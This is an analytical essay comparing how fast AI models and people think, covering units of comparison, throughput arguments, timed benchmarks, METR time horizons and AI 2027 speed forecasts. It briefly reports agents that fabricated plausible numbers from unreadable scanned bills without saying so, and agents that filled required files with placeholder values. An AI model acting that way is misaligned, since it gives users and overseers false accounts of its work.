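| Reasoning steps, written results only | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 21 | 21 |
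| Words against words typed | 37.5 | 2 | 19 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Words against words spoken | 37.5 | 2.7 | 14 | 960 | 960 |
| Words against words read | 37.5 | 4 | 9 | 640 | 640 |

The faster hardware finishes the same text in 1/69 of the time. The clock-rate ratio stays at 10 million, assuming the same 1 GHz clock, because it doesn't depend on how many cycles the chip needs to produce output.

### Mismatched pairs

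Most rows in the table pair a step in the model with a step of roughly the same kind in the brain. If we drop that requirement, the same brain and the same model at 50 tokens a second give almost any ratio:

| Step counted in the model | Against 5 mental operations a second | Against 100 neural steps a second | Against 1,600 gates a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass (50 a second) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
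| Lookup (150 a second) | 30 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Layer-step (3,100 a second) | 620 | 31 | 1.9 |
| Gate (583,100 a second) | 117,000 | 5,800 | 364 |
| Clock cycle (1 billion a second) | 200,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 625,000 |

Counting the chip in gates and the brain in neural steps gives a ratio of 5,800, which is 16 times the ratio for gates on both sides. The ratio is higher because a neural step contains 16 gates, and this comparison counts gates for the chip but not for the brain.

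The error can also overstate the brain's speed. Comparing forward passes with neural steps makes the brain seem twice as fast as the model, though a pass contains thousands of gates and a simple neural step contains 16.

In general, if a finer unit divides each of the model's steps into *a* pieces and each of the brain's steps into *b* pieces, then

new ratio = old ratio × (a ÷ b).

Counting the brain in the old unit is the same as setting *b* to 1. When both sides use the finer unit, the ratio stays the same only if *a* equals *b*. An average layer of Gemma is 188 gates deep and a simple neuron is 16 gates deep, so switching from layers and neurons to gates multiplies the ratio by about 12, from 31 to 364. If a neuron is instead as complicated as its seven-layer imitation, it could be 112 gates deep, and the gate ratio would be about 52, much closer to the layer ratio.

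The clock-rate argument equates one clock cycle with one neural step, but at eight cycles per gate, a chip would need 128 cycles for the 16 gates of a simple neural step. This lowers the speed ratio from 10 million to about 78,000, or to about 11,000 for a neuron of 112 gates. These ratios apply only to hypothetical hardware that never has to wait for data or for a free arithmetic unit.

### Varying the inputs

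The ratios in the first table rest on central estimates, some of which are far more certain than others. The next table keeps the speed at 50 tokens a second and moves the other inputs to the ends of their plausible ranges, choosing each time the combination that gives the lowest or the highest ratio:

| Unit | Lowest | Central | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words against words spoken | 7.5 | 14 | 22 | 3 |
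| Words against words typed | 10 | 19 | 38 | 4 |
| Words against words read | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Layer-steps against neural steps | 9 | 31 | 94 | 10 |
| Matrix multiplications against neural steps | 38 | 187 | 565 | 15 |
| Clock cycles against neural steps | 3 million | 10 million | 53 million | 18 |
| Gates against gates | 8 | 364 | 1,100 | 130 |
| Reasoning steps against mental operations | 0.1 | 0.3 to 30 | 175 | 1,400 |

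The word ratios are the most stable because it is easy to time people reading or typing. The low ends of their ranges use Erdil's conversion, in which 50 tokens make only about 20 words. The lowest reading ratio also assumes that people read nine words a second, which is Zheng and Meister's highest estimate for reading, 45 bits a second, divided by five bits per word.

The layer ratio varies only because the rate of neural steps ranges from 33 to 330 a second. The engineer who proposed a multiplier for every weight also matched one layer with one neural step, but he put the brain's rate at 1,000 a second, which would reduce the ratio to 3. The ratio for matrix multiplications has the same uncertainty, and it is also uncertain which multiplications to include. Leaving out those that do not use stored weights reduces the 373 to 249. The clock-rate ratio depends on both the rate of neural steps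 and whether the clock runs at 1 GHz or at the H100's 1.755 GHz.

The ratio is much less certain when counted in gates. The rate of neural steps adds a factor of ten to the uncertainty, the unknown complexity of a neuron adds a factor of seven, and the rules for counting add a factor of about two. The same rules also have to be used for the brain and the model. Redwood's more powerful gates give Gemma a depth of 5,332 and give a simple neuron with 10,000 inputs a depth of 14 instead of 16. Redwood's method therefore gives a ratio of 5,332 × 50 ÷ 1,400, or about 190, which is roughly half the ratio from the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

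The range for reasoning steps is wider still, mainly because the model's rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 350 steps a second. The upper end assumes seven lookups in every pass, the most that any of the experiments found, and the test for success was only that the model did better than chance. No one has shown that a model can sustain a rate close to that through a long answer.

For the other units, the speed of the service usually matters more than any of these uncertainties. In August 2026, the slowest service that Artificial Analysis tested ran Gemma 4 31B at about 9 tokens a second. With Gemma 3's layer count, the layer ratio is about 6 at that speed and 2,130 on the Groq rack at one token per pass.

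Changing the model as well can raise the ratio further. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on its fixed-weight chip. The model has 32 layers, so that would be 544,000 layer-steps a second, 5,440 times the brain's rate. But Llama 3.1 8B has less than a third of Gemma 3 27B's parameters, and Taalas compressed them heavily, so some of the higher ratio comes from each layer doing less computation.

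### Four conditions for a fair unit

Choosing between ratios of 0.3 and 10 million requires some standard for the unit. A step should do comparable work in both systems. Describing a system in a different way should not change the number of steps. Researchers should be able to measure how many steps each system completes. Finally, the number of steps should predict how long thinking takes. None of the units meets all four conditions:

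| Unit | Comparable work | Same count under any description | Measurable | Predicts thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle | No | No | Yes | Only for one fixed circuit |
| Layer-step | Unclear | No | In the model | Only for one model |
| Gate | Roughly | In principle | In the model | Sets a minimum |
| Word | No | Yes | Yes | Only writing time |
| Reasoning step | Closest | Mostly | Poorly | In principle |

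Clock cycles are a good unit for comparing the same circuit at different speeds. A reply to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that running a fixed circuit at a thousandth of its clock rate makes it exactly a thousand times slower. Cycles don't work for comparing different circuits, because the amount of work done per cycle varies so much between them, and a brain has no clock cycle.

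The number of layer-steps depends heavily on how the model is described. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an attention layer with many heads should count as deeper than a single matrix multiplication. If the attention block, the feedforward block and the four normalisations around them each counted as a layer, Gemma would have 372 layers and the ratio would be 186 instead of 31, though its speed would be the same. The experiments on Qwen 2.5 suggest a similar problem, since the larger model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. Layer-steps predict time well for one model, because tokens times layers is proportional to the time it needs on given hardware, but they do not predict whether a model with twice as many layers needs fewer tokens to solve a problem.

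Counting gates comes closest to solving the problem of description. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth for the function that a network computes, so reorganizing the same calculation into more or fewer layers doesn't change it. But the definition requires the shallowest circuit, which nobody has found for Gemma or for a neuron. The team worries that this circuit could be misleading, since a system may reason through a long series of steps even if some enormous, shallow circuit could reproduce its answers. They suggest that it may be prudent to consider only circuits that experts judge to be natural, which would bring back some of the arbitrariness that the definition removes.

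A gate can represent comparable work in a brain and a transformer if a neuron's sums have limited precision, but nobody knows how many bits of precision they have. The engineer argued that their precision is limited, and that a digital machine can therefore model a neuron without losing performance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume one fixed precision for every number and warn that a network using many more bits needs a different analysis.

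Gate depth predicts time only on an ideal machine with a processor for every gate. A computation 11,662 gates deep, like Gemma's, would take about 62 microseconds on the ideal 1.5 GHz machine considered earlier, but at 50 tokens a second a pass takes 20 milliseconds, about 320 times as long.

Words are easy to count and to time. Tokens are less reliable because each model's tokenizer divides the same sentence differently, so Artificial Analysis has good reason to count every model's output with a single tokenizer. However, word counts include many words that people write without much thought, and they leave out the large amount of thinking people do without writing.

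Programmers write code much more slowly than they can type. In another reply to Erdil's post, a commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour. Setting quality aside, he put this at easily 100 times what an average developer writes unassisted, which implies that the developer writes at most 180 lines an hour. At ten tokens a line, an expert typist could enter those 180 lines in about 11 minutes. The rest of the hour goes to deciding what to write, which typing speed doesn't predict. Erdil objected that if producing output quickly counted as thinking quickly, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4.

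Counting reasoning steps avoids that objection because the unit is the decision itself. Retrieving a fact and using it to find another is a recognizable operation in both people and language models, and dividing a layer in two does not change the number of such steps. The number can change with experience, because an expert may recognize in one step what a beginner works out in five. A model that has memorized a shortcut could also need fewer steps.

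If we knew how many such steps a problem needed and how many each system completed in a second, we could calculate both thinking times. Suppose a problem needs a chain of 30 results. At five operations a second, a person would take six seconds. At 50 tokens a second, Gemma could take anywhere from 0.2 to 20 seconds, depending on how much of the chain it has to write down. That range is too wide to predict which would finish first.

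## Time to finish the same task

Estimates based on step counts range from 0.2 to 20 seconds for Gemma to solve a problem with 30 dependent results. Timing a person and a model on the same problem would resolve this uncertainty. Ege Erdil prefers to compare arithmetic throughput, the number of additions and multiplications a system performs each second, which also avoids counting steps. Several people who replied to his post argued for timing instead.

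### The case for arithmetic throughput

Erdil starts from the trade-off between speed and quality described earlier. He considers tokens per second a poor measure of thinking speed because by that measure GPT-3.5 thinks faster than GPT-4.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil proposes comparing systems by how much arithmetic they take to train and how much they do per token or per second, because the abilities of neural networks depend closely on both amounts. Suppose a small model writes 50 tokens a second using 10¹² operations for each, and a large one writes 20 using 10¹³. The small model performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second and the large one 2 × 10¹⁴. By Erdil's measure the large model is four times as fast, although it writes less than half as many tokens a second.

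He also applies the measure to humanity as a whole. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ operations a second each do a total of 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. If all the world's AI systems together did orders of magnitude more than that, he thinks there would be a good case that AI cognition had become faster than human cognition in an important sense. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, predicts that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 80 million H100s in late 2027. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would do only about 1% of humanity's total.

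One critic objected that operations per second means different things for a chip and a brain. A chip rated at a million operations a second can accept two million numbers each second and return a million results. Nobody can use a brain that way, so its figure of 10¹⁵ is an estimate of internal activity. Erdil replied that the same would be true of a chip wired to run only one neural network, and that its operation count would still be informative about its abilities. Taalas has since built such a chip, and people describe it by its size and speed.

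The same critic pointed out that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to imitate a brain neuron by neuron, but that producing the brain's answers may take fewer. A program could skip the parts of the simulation that don't affect the output, or run them at lower precision. Erdil accepted that better software might one day match GPT-4 with a tenth of the arithmetic, but thought it would still be worth knowing how much is needed today.

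Throughput also does not measure delay, which is its most serious problem as a measure of how fast a system thinks. Suppose two machines run the same model and each writes 1,000 tokens a second in total. If one serves a single conversation and the other divides its output equally among 1,000, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes ten seconds on the first machine and 2.8 hours on the second.

### Tasks that both can do

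That commenter's standard applies only to tasks that both systems can finish. Another participant proposed the same limit, under which a system that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower than one that can.

Erdil replied that by the same logic a calculator would be a faster thinker than GPT-4, which he called an unproductive way to use the idea of thinking speed. The participant agreed that the calculator is faster, but only at arithmetic. He proposed comparing systems more generally on the hardest tasks that both can solve. For GPT-4 and a person, those include writing and programming, which a calculator can't do.

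Erdil wanted a general measure because people use claims about thinking speed to predict that AI will accelerate history. His critic replied that AI would accelerate history only if it could do the work that drives it, such as research, so the relevant comparison is how long each takes to do research. The critic expected language models to be 10 to 100 times faster than people if they learned to do research alone, but thought they might not be faster at all if they needed a long search through many attempts.

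Chess shows how search can have this effect. Erdil cited the chess programs of 1997 as a counterexample to a commenter's claim that whenever people have got an AI to do a task at all, it has done the task far faster than humans. On ordinary computers, those programs needed far more time than Kasparov to play as well as he did. They were rated about 2,400 to 2,500 and Kasparov about 2,800, so by the rating formula they would have scored between 9% and 15% against him. By a common rule of thumb, an engine gains about 60 rating points each time its thinking time doubles, so closing the gap would take five to seven doublings, or roughly 30 to 100 times as long per move.

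The commenter doubted this. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people gained more from the extra time than programs did, because they examined a few good lines very deeply. A home computer with 16 megabytes of memory might also have run out of room before it could use the extra time. A third participant noticed that the two were answering different questions, since Erdil gave extra time only to the engine and the commenter gave it to both sides.

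Erdil's version is the right one for measuring speed because it compares how long each side needs to reach the same standard. By this measure, a home computer in 1997 was much slower than Kasparov at playing chess at his level, even though it examined far more positions per second.

Erdil also called the claim that AI is always faster a tautology, because people announce success only when a machine beats the best humans. Nobody said that computers could play Go when the programs were only as good as strong amateurs. He accepted a weaker version of the claim, that the computing power needed to match top players falls so quickly that machines go from much slower than people to much faster within a short time. A comparison of times is therefore valid only for a particular date and machine.

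### Matched-task time

Matched-task time is the time each system needs to finish the same task at the same quality. For a language model that works alone, it is approximately

time = tokens needed ÷ single-stream speed + time waiting for tools.

The tokens include any reasoning the user never sees. If the model splits the work among several copies, only the tokens in the longest chain count. The waiting time includes the time for web pages to load, for programs to run, and for each new call to the model to produce its first token.

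Suppose a programmer takes an hour to fix a bug. A model that writes 50 tokens a second fixes it with 12,000 tokens and runs the project's tests four times, at 90 seconds each. A newer model writes ten times as fast:

| System | Tokens | Writing | Running tests | Total | Speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | – | – | – | 3,600 s | 1 |
| Model at 50 tokens a second | 12,000 | 240 s | 360 s | 600 s | 6 |
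| Model at 500, same tokens | 12,000 | 24 s | 360 s | 384 s | 9.4 |
| Model at 500, five times the tokens | 60,000 | 120 s | 360 s | 480 s | 7.5 |
| Model at 500, five times the tokens, ten test runs | 60,000 | 120 s | 900 s | 1,020 s | 3.5 |

A model that generates tokens ten times as fast finishes the task only 1.6 times as fast, because the tests take as long as before. If it also reasons at greater length, it finishes only 1.25 times as fast. If it needs ten test runs to find the bug, it finishes later than the slower model.

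Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

In the example, writing took 240 of the 600 seconds, so p is 0.4, and s is 10. The formula gives a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56. Even infinitely fast writing would give a speedup of only 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67.

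### Timed comparisons of people and agents

Few researchers have timed people and AI agents on the same work. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups, including ChatGPT's agent and Manus, and recorded every action.

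On tasks that both humans and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. Each agent action took about three times as long as a human one, so the agents were faster because they took fewer actions. Part of the difference in the number of actions comes from how the recorder counts them, since a single human action might be typing a short phrase while a single agent action might be writing a whole file.

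The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Some of their speed came from skipping work. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. People who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none, partly because they had to check and repair the results. People who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster.

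Agents did much better in a later test. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each at three levels of reasoning effort, on eight projects that building engineers had already finished, such as calibrating a thermal model or predicting when rooms would be occupied. Runs took 9.3 minutes on average, with a median of four minutes. The engineers had reported 8 to 160 working hours per project, which would make the agents roughly 50 to 1,000 times as fast. Agents met every requirement in 79% of runs.

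That ratio is less certain than it seems because the engineers reported their own hours. They were also doing the projects for the first time, so part of the work may have been deciding what to do. Their success rate was 100% because the team accepted a task only if the engineer's own result passed.

The agents also needed a precise request. With the engineers' initial descriptions, they succeeded in 5% of runs, mostly because they delivered reasonable work in a form that the scoring program could not check. Writing a complete request took the engineers a median of 65 minutes. Adding this to the 9.3 minutes reduces the range of speed-ups from 50–1,000 times to 6.5–129 times. A model ten times as fast would cut the total from 74 minutes to 66. Some of the 65 minutes went into specifying the benchmark's scoring rules, and a human colleague would need a request too, so delegating to an agent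 probably adds less than 65 minutes.

Speed and success did not go together in any simple way:

| Model in Buildrix | Average time per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 minutes | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.6 minutes | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 minutes | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.6 minutes | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.5 minutes | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.4 minutes | 78% |

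The fastest model failed most often, consistent with Erdil's trade-off, but the slowest had the second-lowest success rate. The times also depend on the software around each model. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's coding tool and the GPT models in OpenAI's. The GPT models had no internet access, which made one of the eight tasks impossible for them.

On some ordinary errands, agents fail too often for their speed to matter much. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as booking an appointment or filling in a job application, and blocked the final submission to prevent real purchases or bookings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models, passed only a third of the tasks. Its successful runs used a median of 64 browser actions and its failed runs 120, with much of the extra effort spent retrying steps that weren't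 working. Another model, GLM-5, reached the 30-minute time limit on 69 of its 153 runs. Many sites also try to block automated visitors, which slows agents for reasons unrelated to thinking.

Times can also mislead when people and models receive different versions of a task. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an agent that sorts patients' home health readings by urgency, reports median times of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the clinician. It warns against comparing these times with the agent's because the clinicians read a prepared summary of each patient's history, while the agent had to collect the same information itself with 21 software tools.

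### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures relating AI to human working time come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

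A model's time horizon does not measure its speed. If a task takes a person five hours, a model with a five-hour horizon might finish it in ten minutes or in ten hours, and its horizon would be the same. A later model with a ten-hour horizon can do longer tasks, but it may take more time over each one. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace, and says it is commonly misread as how long the AI can work alone.

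METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more serial, more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go and need to look up less information. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found in office work. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the software around it.

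METR's human times are probably on the long side. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, but these people have never seen the project. Someone who already knew it would finish sooner, so agents would have a smaller lead over an experienced employee than over a new one. METR also found that the horizon for tasks on a visual computer screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. That fits the low success rates on everyday websites.

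### Speed multiples in forecasts

Forecasters often express the speed of future AI as a multiple of human thinking speed. Jacob Steinhardt estimated the time for a forward pass as part of such a forecast in 2022. His median guess was that future models would be five times faster than people, with a range from half as fast to 20 times as fast. He added that a provider could make the models another 25 times faster, or 125 times faster than people, by accepting a fifth of the throughput. The delays between chips described earlier would remove most of that gain.

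The scenario AI 2027 uses larger multiples. It gives a leading company in early 2027 about 300,000 copies of its best model, each working at around 20 times human thinking speed. Its forecasters calculated the speed from how fast chips can read memory. They assumed a 2027 chip that reads 720 trillion bytes a second and a model with 10 trillion parameters stored in five trillion bytes. If each chip serves 440 conversations, it must read 16 trillion bytes per pass, including the conversations' caches, so it completes 45 passes a second. If ten chips share one model and serve only ten conversations, they complete about 1,350 passes a second.

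The company would choose something between these extremes. The forecasters settled on 230 passes a second, rising to 430 by the end of the year as the models became smaller. They described their balance between speed and the number of copies as naive speculation.

The fastest forecast speeds depend on quick communication between chips. The forecasters gave their model 250 layers with four matrix multiplications in each, so one pass requires 1,000 multiplications in sequence. Each would have 0.74 microseconds at 1,350 passes a second, or 4.3 at 230. Erdil later estimated 10.8 microseconds per multiplication for H100s, which would limit such a model to about 93 passes a second. The forecasters assumed that the links between chips would be good enough and doubted that communication would change their curves much. Newer hardware has shorter delays, but a model with 10 trillion parameters would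 need to be spread over far more hardware than the models that now hold speed records.

Converting passes into human speeds requires a figure for how fast a person thinks. Rating a model that produces 230 tokens a second at 20 times human speed implies that a person thinks at 11.5 tokens, or about nine words, a second. The forecast's summary equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies ten words a second. People speak at fewer than three words a second and read at about four, so compared with speech the same model would be about 65 times faster instead of 20. The conversion is therefore conservative, but nobody has measured silent thought in words per second, and the right figure might differ between kinds of thinking.

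By the same conversion, GPT-6 Astra thinks at about 4.5 times human speed when it generates 52 tokens a second, and GPT-5.6 Sol thinks at 65 times human speed when it generates the 750 tokens a second reported on Cerebras hardware. The text speeds in AI 2027 are therefore plausible. Whether a system that writes 65 times as fast as a human also finishes its work 65 times as fast depends on two further assumptions.

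Thinking 20 times faster than a person makes a model 20 times faster at a task only under two assumptions. The first is that the model needs no more words than a person would for the same thought. If it needed five times as many, it would be only four times as fast. The second is that nothing else takes time, and the forecasters don't claim this for research as a whole. In early 2027, when the copies think 20 times faster than people, they expect AI research to advance only four times as fast as it would without AI. They also expect the share of the company's computing power spent on experiments to rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, because experiments become a more important bottleneck once AI does the thinking. If a 20-fold speed-up were the only change, Amdahl's law would give a fourfold gain when thinking made up 79% of the original time. This is only an illustration, because the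 number of copies and their skill also affect progress.

### Failures, training and parallel copies

Matched-task time exists only for tasks that both sides can do. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent has no completion time on the third it never solved. Averaging over only its successes favors the agent, since the tasks it solves are probably the ones that suit it best.

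One way to include failures is to suppose that a person does the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent takes time t and succeeds with probability p, and the person takes time H, the average time is

t + (1 − p) × H.

For an eight-hour project in Buildrix, the formula gives 9.3 + 0.21 × 480, or about 110 minutes, which is 4.4 times as fast as the engineer alone. Even an instant agent with the same success rate would be at most 4.8 times as fast, because failures limit the gain as the test runs did in the example. In ClawBench, where the best model passed a third of the tasks, the limit is 1.5 times. The formula assumes that someone notices each failure at once, but Jiang and colleagues found agents that filled the required files with placeholder values when a simulator or data source was missing. Finding such failures would add time.

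Another objection is that timing a task leaves out training. Erdil wants to count training as well, because it may take months and an enormous amount of computation to produce a model that answers in seconds. But timing a person also leaves out years of school. Both come before the task, and it is reasonable to ignore them when predicting how soon a piece of work will be ready. They matter more when the work requires a skill that neither the person nor the model has yet. One participant in the debate over Erdil's post noted that GPT-2 saw a great deal of arithmetic in training and still couldn't do it reliably, and that the brain seems to need less data than language models do.

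Parallel copies are harder to account for, because they can shorten the time for a task without making any one copy faster. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes ARTEMIS, an agent that looks for security holes in a network. When a scan finds something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately starts a sub-agent to investigate it, and several may run at once while the scanning continues. A human tester working alone has to investigate the same leads in turn. The reported total cost of $291.47, at $18.21 an hour, implies that the agent ran for 16 hours, but the sub-agents' combined working time could have been much longer.

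A fair comparison therefore has to specify what resources each side may use. Comparing one person with one stream of tokens measures the speed of thought. If the model runs on a company's whole cluster, the result instead reflects how much computing the company can buy. Five human testers would also find holes sooner than one. The comparison must also specify whether it counts working hours or calendar time, since a 160-hour project takes an engineer four weeks, while an agent can run all night. In calendar time, the agents in Buildrix would be about 4,300 times as fast on the longest project, rather than 1,000 times.

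The 300,000 AI copies in AI 2027, each thinking 20 times faster than a person, would together do as much thinking as six million people working at the same time. They could match those people on a problem that divides into six million independent parts. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, only one copy could contribute, and it would finish at most 20 times sooner than a person.
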